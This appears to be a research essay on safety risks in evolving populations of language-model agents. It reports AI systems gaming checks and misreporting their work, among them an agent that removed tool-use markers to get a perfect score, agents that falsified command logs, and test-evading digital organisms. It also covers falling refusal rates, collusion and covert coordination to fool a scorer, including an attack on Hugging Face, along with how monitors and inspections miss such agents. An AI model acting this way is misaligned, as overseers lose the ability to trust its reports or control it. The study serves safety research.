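Kumar and colleagues could detect the growth in generality because the human warriors came from outside the evolving line. Scores against other members of the line can't show this. In a finance population, a filings agent may win every turn over the other filings agents because their prompts are worse, and still misread the filings. Its income will reflect the mistake only if the reward for the final answer does.

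## How sub-agents come to pursue unintended goals

If a filings agent misreads filings and still earns reward, the reward doesn't penalize that fault. An agent that worked towards an outcome its designers didn't want would be a bigger problem, because it could find ways around their corrections. An agent's success alone isn't evidence of such a goal. A parasite can earn reward and spread without working towards any outcome, although Abram Demski calls Holland's parasites "malign" in *The Credit Assignment Problem*.

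### A test for goals

Blocking a sub-agent's usual route to an outcome is one way to test whether it has a goal. If it reaches the same outcome by a means it hasn't used before, the outcome is probably its goal. If it repeats its old behaviour or stops, the behaviour was probably a habit.

Suppose a language model grades the finance population's answers and gives higher grades to any that end with "all figures verified". The table shows how three agents might do well in this population, and what each would do after the designers changed the rules.

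| Sub-agent | Why it does well | Change of rules | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the phrase to every answer because its prompt includes it | The phrase raises the grade | The grader ignores the phrase | Keeps adding the phrase |
| Never bids | An agent that pays nothing can't go bankrupt | The program starts charging rent | Still never bids, and goes bankrupt |
| Plans how to get a high grade | It has worked out that the phrase helps | The grader ignores the phrase | Tries something else, such as inventing a source |

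Only the planning agent passes the test. The agent with the fixed phrase exploits the proxy as mechanically as H59, the Eurisko heuristic that added its name to other heuristics' discoveries. The agent that never bids has a trait that helps it survive whatever the task is, but it does nothing to avoid the rent, which suggests that it has no urge to survive.

Designers need to freeze the population during the test. Otherwise a rewritten prompt might contain a new phrase that fools the grader, and selection might spread it. The population would then reach the old outcome by new means, although no agent had planned anything. The obstacle also has to be unfamiliar, because an agent could get past a familiar one by following a fixed list of fallbacks.

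*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition based on a system's internal workings. A system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

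The blocking test is easier to run, since it needs no access to the inside of a neural network. But it can miss a goal if the agent isn't capable enough to get around the obstacle. A single test may also fail to identify the goal, because an agent that invents a source might be after a high grade, a quick finish or the money.

### The argument for unintended goals

The argument for expecting unintended goals in an evolving population has five premises. "Measured fitness" here means the score or account balance that the program uses to decide which agents to copy.

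1. Selection keeps whatever raised measured fitness.
2. Measured fitness differs somewhere from the designers' objective.
3. Variation finds the difference.
4. The resulting behaviour persists in new situations.
5. Some of the sub-agents can plan.

The argument leads only to agents with habits that exploit the proxy, unless the agents can plan, in which case they could pursue the exploit as a goal.

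The Price equation supports the claim about selection, but it also shows that copying errors can work against selection. In a small population over a short run, chance and the rewriting of prompts may matter more than fitness, as Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral markets suggest. This objection applies most to traits that give a small advantage. A trait that doubles an agent's number of descendants will usually spread once more than a few agents have it.

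**The gap between score and objective.** Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four ways this happens, and all of them could occur in the finance population:

- The top scorer may owe part of its score to luck.
- Good answers may tend to be long, so the population evolves padding that adds length without quality.
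- A measure that works for ordinary answers may fail for extreme ones.
- An agent may deliberately manipulate the measure.

Demski and Garrabrant expect these failures to appear roughly in this order as optimization gets stronger. So if a population has shown only luck and padding, that is little evidence of how it will behave under stronger selection.

Even an exact check of an agent's result may leave out how the agent achieved it. Blocks World allows an exact check, since the copied stack either matches the template or doesn't. The hide-and-seek reward was exact in the same sense, and the seekers still learned to ride boxes.

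Human graders add another risk because agents can mislead them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models an AI's fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deception. An AI with 6 units from capability and none from deception loses to one with 5 from capability and 3 from deception, and an AI with 6 and 3 beats both. The paper proves that evolution in this model pushes both parts towards their maximum.

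The proof assumes that offspring inherit the two traits independently and that a value, once reached, can persist in some line of descendants. It also assumes that deception benefits agents, so it can't show how often that is true. Replacing human judgement with objective criteria would remove the pressure to deceive human graders, according to the paper, but agents could still exploit the new criteria.

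**Finding the exploit.** A difference between score and objective does no harm if no agent ever finds it. For example, an agent that can only search company filings may have no way to reach an answer key. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search that proceeds by small changes, such as a genetic algorithm, may never reach a high-scoring program if all the programs similar to it score badly.

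This protection weakens as designers generate more variants and select more strictly. *Embedded Agency* gives a formula for the worst case. Suppose designers have a trusted source of variants whose scores are wrong by at most c on average. If they choose at random from the top fraction f, they overestimate their choice by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.1, the expected overestimate is at most 1 unit if they choose from the top 10%, and at most 10 if they choose from the top 1%. The limit is higher for a smaller fraction because all the errors might be concentrated among the highest scorers.

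Language models also change how variation works. A model that rewrites prompts can read a description of a failure and propose a working exploit in one step, without first producing versions that perform worse. It might instead recognise the exploit as dishonest and leave it out.

An exploit that depends on one grader's weakness should stop earning reward when the grader changes. Continued selection should then remove it, but this takes generations and doesn't happen in a frozen population.

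Selection also can't separate two agents that have always behaved alike. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. If every door in training is red, an agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent may skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned. The maze is a thought experiment, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

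**Planning without a lasting goal.** An agent that can plan may have no objective beyond its current step. Rohin, commenting on the forum post *subsystem alignment*, says he doesn't recheck every word he writes. He doubts that the part of him writing a post has a long-term preference for making it as good as possible. A filings agent may likewise plan one search, finish it and stop.

This objection is stronger against some dangers than others. An agent could invent a source to improve its grade on one question without having any objective beyond that question. But it would need a longer-lasting objective to behave well during testing so that it could misbehave later.

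### Language models can already plan

A Hayek agent began as random code, so evolution would have had to build any ability to plan from nothing. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when it pays for a training process to do this. The process can spend effort tuning fixed responses to each situation, or it can build a system that searches for a response when a situation arises. They measure both kinds of effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. The training process chooses x to maximise:

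(P − f(x)) / N + x

Here P is the total training effort, N is the number of situations that need different responses, and x is the amount of searching the trained system does in each one. Building a system that can search this much takes f(x) of the training effort. The rest is divided among the N situations, whereas the system can use all of its own search on whichever situation it is in.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best x is 1, out of a total of 500.5 bits applied to each situation. With 20 situations, the best x is 10, out of a total of 55 bits. In this model, evolution is less likely to produce planning in specialists that handle a few kinds of situations than in a generalist. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting tasks for this reason. They also expect a penalty on computing time to discourage internal search, and the Hayek machine's tiny tax on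 each instruction is such a penalty.

Language-model agents can still plan. The agents in Qi and colleagues' Economy of Minds all share one model, so each starts its first task with whatever planning ability that model has. Restricting an agent to one tool limits how it can use that ability but doesn't remove it. Selection can change only how the prompts direct the model. Replacing "find the correct figure" with "get the highest grade" when a prompt is copied could give the new agent an unintended goal in one step.

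Agents built on a language model may also benefit from its safety training, which Baum's rules could not. If the shared model has learned to refuse harmful requests, every agent starts out inclined to refuse them, and selection can't alter the weights that produce this behaviour. This makes an unintended goal less likely to take hold than the five premises suggest. But the same weights can produce different behaviour when the prompt or memory changes, so agents may stop refusing even if the model is frozen.

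### Learned optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that is itself an optimizer, and "base optimizer" for the process that produced it. In an evolving population, selection is the base optimizer, and a sub-agent that plans could be a mesa-optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two problems that designers might otherwise confuse. In an outer alignment problem, the population's score differs from what the designers want, as when the grader rewards the phrase "all figures verified". In an inner alignment problem, an agent's objective differs from the score. For example, the grader may reward correct answers while an agent aims for long ones, because long answers happened to be correct during training. A better grader would fix the first problem, but it might not affect the second until a situation arose in which long answers were wrong.

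Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an analogy, not as evidence about machine learning. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it produced brains that pursue many other things, and some people decide not to have children.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) also describes deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer understands how it is being selected and performs well so that its objective will survive. In a population, such an agent would score as well as an honest one for as long as the scores affected its survival. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that existing systems certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. They chose theoretical arguments over experiments partly because they saw no reliable way to tell whether a neural network was an optimizer.

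### Subsystem alignment

*Embedded Agency* asks how to build one agent from parts that don't work against one another, a problem Demski and Garrabrant call subsystem alignment. In their example, an agent that builds houses assigns the stairs to one of its parts. If that part's only goal is good stairs, it may build good stairs that ruin the house. The part becomes a second house-builder if its goal covers everything that makes a good house, and the division of labour is lost.

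A sub-agent needs a smaller goal that still depends on the larger one. But it is difficult to reward a sub-agent for doing a task without also rewarding it for convincing the rest of the system that it has done it. The market in Economy of Minds has this difficulty at every step. If agent B's wake-up condition depends on a written report, agent A can earn B's payment either by preparing the state B needs or by only writing a convincing report that it has.

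Demski and Garrabrant also warn against designs that work only while the parts are about equally capable. A checking agent may catch every false report from the agents it started with but miss false reports from their descendants. Evolution makes this more likely because it changes the agents' relative abilities without anyone deciding that it should.

Testing may not establish whether a sub-agent will pursue its intended goal if designers can't understand what they are testing. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with a program that should print only the number 1, but might print 0 after a long delay. To rule that out by observation alone, a tester would have to wait longer than the longest delay that any program of the same length could produce. That time grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. This is a worst case. Designers can at least read a language-model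 agent's prompt, although they can't read its weights in the same way.

### Whether the parts are agents

Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to describe parts of a mind as agents. In a single neural network, nothing marks where one part ends and another begins. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. *Embedded Agency* concedes that treating a system's beliefs and decisions as separate agents isn't very realistic.

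Other accounts give the parts of a system a larger role. Shard theory describes a trained system's values as many separate influences on its decisions, each active in certain contexts. *Selection processes for subagents* lists five processes that might produce agents inside a larger system. In one of them, goals vary in separable ways, which favours specialised parts. Some alignment researchers model a rational mind as a market in which internal traders bid to control actions and vote on what the whole mind should value.

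In the market model, a rich trader could vote to reward a task it finds easy. If its rivals found the task easy too, they would bid up the price of acting until the profit disappeared, so to keep its profit, the trader would have to get the mind to reward something only it could do.

In an evolving population, part of this dispute is settled, because the program gives each sub-agent its own prompt, balance and descendants. It remains unclear whether each sub-agent also has its own goal. A sceptic could say that the shared language model is a general tool that plans for whatever goal the prompt supplies and has no goal of its own. Even if this is right, the model and prompt together may work around obstacles to an unintended outcome, which the blocking test can detect.

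### Score gaming in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an evolved agent that exploited its score. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the record of a task grew very long, their language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to write out a tool command and its supposed result without using the tool. It once reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. In a side experiment, the researchers tried to evolve agents that did this less often.

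To detect the fault, the program added markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents earned up to one point for avoiding these imitations. Those with no imitations could earn up to one more point for using tools every time they called the model. The program averaged the score over three software tasks.

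One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without gaming the metric. Its lineage had learned to record tool use better and to delete invented results. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its lineage by removing the code that added the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The checker then found no imitations because the model had no markers to imitate, but the underlying problem remained.

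Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents, and report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see that code. This suggests that the agents used information about the scoring, as a planner would. But a comment in the changed code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which could have been an ordinary attempt to tidy the record. The researchers don't report restoring the markers to see whether the same agent would find another way to fool the checker.

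Lineages in this experiment competed only for the chance to become parents, not for turns on a shared task. The result is good evidence that variation can produce an exploit quickly, but it doesn't establish that the agent had a goal of its own. Across their work on the system, Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

### Lower refusal rates after self-improvement

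Safety training can also weaken without anyone rewarding unsafe behaviour. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested agents with requests for harmful code before and after letting them improve at ordinary tasks.

| What changed | Requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, after three rounds of software tasks | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow, after 20 rounds of redesign | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

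In the memory experiment, the agent summarised strategies from its earlier work and received these summaries in its instructions, while the model's weights stayed the same. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories only as references, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9%. Such a quick change suggests that the agent was partly following the examples in its instructions and had not acquired a lasting aim.

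The redesigned workflow made three independent attempts at each request and then chose one. Shao and colleagues found that this selection step could favour the most detailed answer, which made harmful answers worse. In one case it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation. A preference for detail was enough to cause this, without any part of the workflow needing an unsafe goal.

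Another experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour on test questions stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. This comes closer to an unintended goal, but the reported results don't show whether the agent would have turned to discounts or flattery if refunds had been unavailable.

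In each memory experiment, a single agent changed. The workflow search included a form of selection because it compared designs and kept the best performer. But the parts of a workflow didn't compete with one another or leave descendants.

### Habits learned from experience and imitation

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong et al., 2025) argues that experience can push agents past a point where they abandon their trained behavior for self-interested strategies. In one experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems with a coding tool, for a penalty of 0.7 units, or by reasoning alone, for a penalty of 0.2. A correct answer was worth 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agent kept a record of its results on easy problems, and the researchers then tested it on hard ones.

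The prices made it sensible to skip the tool on easy problems. On a hard problem, the tool cost only 0.5 units more, so it was worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The table compares agents before and after five rounds of this experience. The researchers used two training methods, DPO and GRPO, to encourage appropriate tool use.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
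|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

The two specially trained versions lost the most accuracy and finished below the ordinary Qwen model. However, these results don't fit a self-interested strategy very well. Under the experiment's payoff rules, the GRPO version's average payoff on a hard problem fell from about 2.5 units to 2.0. An agent that planned to maximise its payoff would have kept using the tool where it helped. The agents seem instead to have carried a habit from easy problems to hard ones, which supports the premise about persistence but not the one about planning.

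A second experiment put eight agents in a game where they could collude. If enough colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, each colluder lost 20%, and agents that stayed out kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw all the choices and results. When the game required four colluders, untrained agents initially chose to collude 76.8% of the time, compared with 35.7% for agents trained with GRPO not to collude.

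Over three rounds, collusion spread when it needed only two or four agents and declined when it needed six or eight. In one game with GRPO-trained agents, the number of colluders rose from five to seven and then to all eight. The agents competed for reward, but there was no selection, since the same eight stayed throughout and collusion spread because they imitated success rather than because colluders left more descendants. The game allowed only two choices, so the agents could not find a new way to reach a blocked outcome.

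Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods provide limited protection, but DPO-trained agents did better than ordinary models in one of their experiments. Eight agents bargained over a number, some assigned to raise it and the rest to lower it. Ordinary models increasingly acted against their assigned roles over six rounds, while such violations stayed low among the DPO-trained agents.

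### What would count as evidence

*Evolving Deception* (2026) may be the experiment closest to the full argument. Language-model agents competed for bids and revised their strategies between attempts. Across 50 scenarios and six models, they drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could have worked. One agent began to win bids after it adopted deceptive strategies, although its abilities had not changed. Competition therefore favoured deception in this setting, but the agents were revising their own strategies, so the result doesn't show that selection among lineages would have the same effect.

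Neither these experiments nor the population experiments described earlier show a planning sub-agent with a goal of its own that arose through selection in a competing population. Lineages did compete in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, but the agents never knew the payment rule, so short answers spread because they were profitable, not because the agents planned to save money.

To test directly whether selection leads agents to pursue an unintended outcome, researchers could let lineages compete under a score with a known loophole, then freeze the population and close the loophole in a way the agents had never encountered. They would count how often each agent found another route to the same outcome. They would also need to test the founding agents, because the shared language model may have been able to find such routes from the start. Testing descendants from a neutral run, in which the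 program copied agents at random, would show whether rewriting alone had produced the change. If agents from the competitive run found new routes much more often than both other groups, selection would be the most likely explanation.

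## Why such a population is hard to inspect

Researchers running that experiment would know which loophole to look for, and they could stop the population from changing during the tests. Inspectors of a working population usually have to look for faults that nobody planted, in agents that selection may replace before the tests end.

### Safe members can form an unsafe whole

Suppose one agent in a finance population can read clients' private records, another can read web pages, and a third can send email. None of them can leak the records alone, because the first can't send anything and the third has never seen them. But if a web page contains an instruction to forward the records, the agents might leak them together, with each passing its part of the job to the next. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) advises against giving all three abilities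 to one agent. Dividing the abilities among specialists removes the danger only if the program also controls what the specialists pass on.

Attackers have already used this gap. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) describes a hacking group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. The group had Anthropic's model Claude divide a spying operation into harmless-looking subtasks, then gave them to other copies of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring failed when the work was divided this way. People planned the division in this case, but a population of specialists divides its tasks routinely.

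*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that agents can be safe individually but unsafe as a group. It calls an agent unsafe if it ever runs a program from some dangerous set. The proof shows that such groups exist but not how common they are. The paper also proves that no general method can predict whether even one agent is safe, and that limits on memory and running time make prediction possible in principle but still impractical.

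Testing groups of agents as well as individual agents takes far more work. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, while a thousand form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The order in which agents act also matters, because each one leaves a state that determines which agents become active next.

Experiments have found behaviour in groups of agents that the agents did not show alone. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which populations of language-model agents developed a shared bias that was absent when they were tested individually. Anderson cites a finding by Shen and colleagues that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

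Several checkers give less protection than they seem to when they all run on one model, as the agents in Economy of Minds do. If three checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 0.1% of errors get past all three. If they all miss the same errors, 10% get past. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how alike such agents can be. In one test, 18 of 30 agents that started together chose the same name for their branch of a shared project. Repeated requests that would be a nuisance from one agent can stop the system from working when a whole group makes them. In another of the paper's tests, agents competing for limited computing capacity sent 2.4 million job requests in a single run, and the system accepted 117.

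*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warned that developers were testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact. Eighteen months later, Anderson found little improvement. The safety documents that laboratories publish with new models contained one business simulation with several agents and some basic group tests for a single Anthropic model.

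### Selection among agents that all pass

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, the 2026 survey cited earlier for its argument from incentives, uses the term "Simpson's paradox of safety" for the danger that every agent meets its safety requirement while competition makes the population less safe. The name fits only loosely, because in the statistical paradox a trend that holds inside every group reverses in the total, as when the share of grabbers rose in both teams but fell overall.

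*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that selection can push a population's average past a certified limit while each agent's rate stays fixed. In the earlier harm-rate example, suppose designers had accepted any agent with a rate of up to 10% but wanted the average to stay below 5%. By generation 25 the average was 5.4%, although every agent would still have met the 10% limit.

That result is about a mathematical model, and the survey says only that the effect "can arise". Neither work reports measuring it in a real population. The group effects that Pierucci and colleagues and Anderson cite come from interaction without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues studied markets that had selection, but they measured accuracy, and their agents were not all passing a test at the start.

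Cadotte also proves that two lineages can grow together even if each would shrink alone. Suppose an agent leaves an average of 0.8 descendants when its lineage is alone and 1.2 when the other lineage is present. After ten generations, a lineage of 100 would shrink to about 11 alone or grow to about 619 with the other, if the program had room for that many. The fake checker and agent B are such a pair, because neither can earn anything without the other.

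A change of rules can have a similar effect. Suppose that under one rule each agent of type X leaves two of type Y, and each Y leaves none. Under a second rule, each Y leaves two Xs, and each X leaves none. Under either rule alone, the population dies out within two generations. But if the program starts with a population of Xs and alternates between the rules, beginning with the first, the population doubles every generation. An inspector who tested each rule separately would expect the population to die out.

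*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) provides experimental evidence that safety depends on the rules as well as the agents. The researchers changed only the consequences that agents faced, keeping the task, objectives and prompt format the same. Compared with a reference standard, agents running on Gemini 3 Pro were 63 percentage points more cooperative under one rule and 44 points more exploitative under another. Two of the rules differed only in which agents bore the consequences, yet one was the least safe in 48% of the situations tested and the other was never the least safe. The agents' explanations of their choices didn't distinguish between these two rules. The researchers studied Gemini 3 Pro closely because it showed the sharpest differences, and several of the patterns reversed with other models. Still, approving a set of agents under one rule gives little assurance about how they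 will behave under another.

### Finding who caused a result

Suppose a filings agent copies a figure from the wrong year, a second agent uses it in a calculation, and a checker approves the answer. An inspector could ask what would have happened if one agent had done its job properly. Correcting either the filings agent or the checker would have prevented the error, so each appears fully responsible. If two agents had separately supplied the same wrong figure, correcting only one might have changed nothing, and each would appear blameless.

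The agent responsible for a problem may not be among those that look suspicious. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes an experiment with GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. GenProg scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring program then gave full marks to it and its peers, so most of the perfect scorers contained no trace of the exploit.

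Agents can also leave misleading evidence. When Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions for rewriting the same software, the agents began to sabotage one another. They installed malicious code and disguised some of it as another agent's work.

Hammond and colleagues say more work is needed on who is morally responsible and legally liable for harm that no single AI system caused. When agents evolve, the model that rewrote an agent's prompt, the rule that rewarded the agent's parent and the designers who chose both may also share the blame for a fault, and the parent may no longer exist.

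### Sampling and turnover

The populations in the 2026 experiments are small enough to test every member, but the Hayek machine's had about a thousand. Suppose 5 of 1,000 agents are unsafe and an inspector tests 20 at random. The chance of missing all five is:

(980/1000) × (979/999) × (978/998) × (977/997) × (976/996) ≈ 0.90

The inspector would have to test 450 agents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe agent. This assumes that the test always recognises an unsafe agent. If an unsafe agent does harm on 10% of tasks and the inspector gives each agent ten tasks, an unsafe agent has about a 35% chance of doing no harm during the test. The chance of finding no unsafe agents in a sample of 20 then rises to about 94%.

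Sampling agents at random also doesn't account for how often each one acts. If the five unsafe agents win 10% of all turns, a random sample of 20 turns misses them only 12% of the time. But if they win only one turn in 10,000, because they act only in rare situations, a sample of that size will almost always miss them.

Turnover makes even a thorough inspection go out of date. If the program replaces half of a population of 1,000 at random each generation, an inspector who tested every agent would have results for about 500 current members after one generation, 250 after two and 125 after three. If the inspector instead tests 20 untested agents each generation, the number of tested members settles at about 40, or 4% of the population, because the program then removes about 20 of them each generation.

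Faulty agents can persist in the population even if every faulty lineage dies out. In a simple version of a case that Cadotte analyses, rewriting produces five new unsafe agents per generation, and each unsafe agent leaves half a successor on average. The number of unsafe agents settles at ten, because ten agents leave five successors and rewriting adds five more. An inspector who followed any one lineage would see it die out, even though the population still contained unsafe agents.

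*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* describes a related problem of slow erosion, in which every change is too small to cause concern. Suppose a checking agent catches 95% of errors and each successor is 5% less likely than its parent to catch one. The first successor catches about 90%, which may look like ordinary variation, but the tenth catches 57%. An inspector who compared each agent only with its parent would miss this decline. The survey argues from theory that inspectors need to compare agents with much earlier ancestors, and does not report such a decline in a measured lineage.

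Freezing the population before testing stops both turnover and erosion, but the results may not carry over to another population grown from the same starting agents. Qi and colleagues' mathematics population finished at about 57% accuracy when trained on easy problems first and about 47% when trained on hard problems first.

### Communication that nobody specified

Agents in Economy of Minds have no private channel, but each reads the state of the work that earlier agents left. Any record that two agents can see may be enough for them to coordinate. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings, so an inspector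 searching for messages about price-fixing would have found none.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger case, which occurred in July 2026 during an OpenAI test of cyberattack skills. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, concluded that the attack's main purpose was apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

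The agents also developed a division of labour the test's designers had not planned. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents' records, nine contained assignments that led back to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the group information. An inspector who read only one such agent's record might not understand what the agent was trying to achieve.

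The investigation shows how much work such a group can create for inspectors. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They had about 1,300 records, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of them. These reading agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. In about 7% of the records, the agents under investigation had falsified some of the entries showing which commands they ran, although every case METR found was a small, obvious test.

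These agents were copies of existing models. They did not bid for turns or leave offspring, so the incident is evidence about coordination, not selection. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they accepted assignments so readily. Anderson notes that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test, so the incident doesn't show that monitoring would have failed. Anderson also notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined were probably not typical.

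Hidden communication could become more common under competition if it helped agents earn money, but competition could also discourage it. Unlike the OpenAI agents, agents in a market are rivals, so one that shares a useful method may be helping another to outbid it.

### When inspection becomes selection

An inspection that removes agents also favours the ones it fails to catch. Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, discovered this by accident. As *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains, Avida's digital organisms are small programs that copy themselves. Performing tasks such as adding two numbers earns them extra processor time, which lets them copy themselves faster.

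According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, without the complication of faster copying. He set up his system to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to copy at all in the test, even though they copied faster than their parents in their normal environment.

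Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the normal one. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the rewarding tasks only some of the time. A mutant that did so half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and the mutants that got through could later copy faster. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

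Mutation produced programs that reacted differently to different inputs, and a few happened to stop copying themselves on the test inputs. The system deleted fast copiers that kept going and spared those that stopped, so the ones that stopped filled the population. Without the deletions, stopping on those inputs would have brought no advantage. When Ofria changed the inputs, the population reached the same outcome in a new way. An individual agent that did this would pass the earlier test for having a goal, but here selection produced the behavior, and no organism needed to know that it was in a test.

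The same process can distort an inspector's estimate of how many unsafe agents remain. Suppose a large population contains 1,000 unsafe agents. In each round, an inspection catches 80% of the 900 conspicuous ones and 10% of the 100 that are hard to detect. The first round catches 730, or 73%. Even with no copying at all, the remaining agents change as follows:

| After round | Conspicuous | Hard to detect | Share the next round catches |
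|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 73% |
| 1 | 180 | 90 | 57% |
| 2 | 36 | 81 | 32% |
| 3 | 7 | 73 | 16% |

The inspections are still worthwhile, because three rounds remove 92% of the unsafe agents. But the fourth round finds only about 13 more. An inspector who assumed that this round had caught 73% of the remaining unsafe agents, as the first round did, would conclude that five were left, when there would actually be 67.

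Anderson expects that any process that breaks up groups of cooperating agents will similarly leave the most covert and persistent ones. He notes that OpenAI once cleared the agents' message board without realising what it was, and that the agents later set it up again. This shows that the agents were persistent, but not that their persistence had evolved.

If an inspection's results never affect payment, survival or copying, the inspection creates no such pressure, but it also doesn't remove any unsafe agents.

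### Why a population might be easier to inspect

Hyland and colleagues argue that systems of small specialists are inherently safer than single large models. Designers can state what each specialist may read and do, test it on its own job, and keep a record of what it passes to others. If something goes wrong, they can replace one specialist and see whether the fault disappears. A large model has no comparable divisions, and removing a harmful ability from it may damage useful ones. Hyland and colleagues accept that specialists usually provide less general ability for the same amount of computing, and don't claim that such systems are better for every task. Their argument is mainly about specialists whose limits designers choose, and evolution preserves those limits only where copying can't change them.

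The strongest evidence for this view comes from existing populations. Baum and Durdanovic examined the actions and bids of the agents in their trained Hayek machine and could explain how it solved block puzzles. In Economy of Minds, an inspector has only two prompts, a bid and a balance to check for each agent. Qi and colleagues' records of chip-design runs show each agent's wealth over time. In one run, both descendants of an agent that summarised earlier trials went bankrupt. In another, a planning lineage produced two successful offspring and kept winning auctions. An inspector can use these records, which have no equivalent in a large neural network, to see which lineages are gaining influence before reading any prompts.

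The advantages depend on what the offspring inherit:

| Advantage | Prompts on a shared model | Agent code | Network weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can read what changed | Yes, in ordinary language | Yes, with programming skill | No; they have to infer it from behaviour |
| Designers can undo a change | Yes, by restoring the old text | Yes, by restoring the old code | Only by restoring a saved copy of the whole network |
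| Specialists stay within their limits | Yes, if the program controls their tools | Only if agents can't edit the code that sets the limits | Yes, if the program controls their access |
| Payments leave a record | Yes, in Economy of Minds | Yes, in the Hayek machine; the Darwin Gödel Machine has no payments | No, in population based training, which has no payments |

An agent's prompts are readable, but they only partly show how it will behave, because their effect depends on the model. In Shao and colleagues' memory experiment, summaries of ordinary software work made an agent refuse far fewer harmful requests. Reading code has the same limitation when the code calls a language model, since the programmer can't read the model's weights. Automatic scanning can also miss deliberate attacks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* reports that the built-in security scanner in Hermes, an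 open-source framework for agents that modify themselves, blocked only 1 of 40 attacks made through the self-modification process.

Small specialists are easier to restrict than to understand, because limiting a specialist's tools doesn't narrow the abilities of the general language model it runs on. The Hayek machine's agents didn't run on such a model, so their abilities were narrow.

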